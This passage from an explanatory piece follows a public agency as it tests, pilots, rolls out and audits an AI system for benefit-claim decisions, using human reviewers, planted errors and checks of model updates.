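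A parallel run during the same weeks gives the error rates of the caseworkers and of the system, each working alone. The agency then tests its reviewers by planting errors in their work. With 8 minutes for each refusal, they overturn 25 per cent of the wrong ones and 4 per cent of the right ones. With 20 minutes, they overturn 60 per cent and 2 per cent. For a full year's claims, these results imply:

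| | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 1,200 | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| System alone | 1,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| System, with 8 minutes' review of refusals | 1,125 | 3,040 | 4,165 |
| System, with 20 minutes' review of refusals | 600 | 2,770 | 3,370 |

The system alone makes a third fewer errors than caseworkers but wrongly refuses more people. Eight minutes of review brings wrongful refusals slightly below the caseworkers' level but increases errors overall. Twenty minutes of review results in fewer wrongful refusals and fewer total errors than either the system alone or the shorter review. It takes another 3,000 hours a year, or about six hours for each additional wrongful refusal it prevents. The agency decides the extra time is worthwhile and hires enough reviewers before it goes any further.

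The agency then runs a pilot of 1,000 claims from people who have had notice and a chance to opt out. Experts recheck every refusal within days. If review works as well as it did in the test, about six wrongful refusals should remain. The agency agrees to stop the pilot if there are 12 or more. If review works that well, the pilot would still be stopped by chance about one time in fifty. If the reviewers caught nothing, it would be stopped about four times in five. To continue, the agency also needs evidence that reviewers spend about 20 minutes on a refusal and that claimants understand the letters.

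The agency then gives the system to a random half of its 40 offices for six months. Experts recheck 500 refusals from each half without knowing which offices they came from. The agency uses the share found to be wrong to estimate wrongful refusals per 1,000 claims, since the two halves may refuse claims at different rates. It also compares waiting times and random samples of payments. The other 20 offices get the system only if wrongful refusals have fallen and no group of claimants is clearly worse off.

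Once the system is in full use, the agency reviews all 15,000 recommended refusals, spends 20 minutes checking each of 2,000 randomly chosen payments, and sets aside 3,000 claims for people to decide without the AI. This takes about 8,700 hours a year, or a little over five full-time staff. The agency also gives reviewers new planted errors throughout the year.

Nine months later, the supplier gives notice of a new model. On 2,000 closed claims that the supplier has never seen, the two versions disagree about 90. Experts find that the new version is right on 60 of these and the old one on 30. The new version therefore makes fewer errors in the test, but 25 of the 30 claims that only it gets wrong are from self-employed people. The agency keeps the old version until the supplier has fixed the fault and the new one passes the same test on a fresh set of claims.
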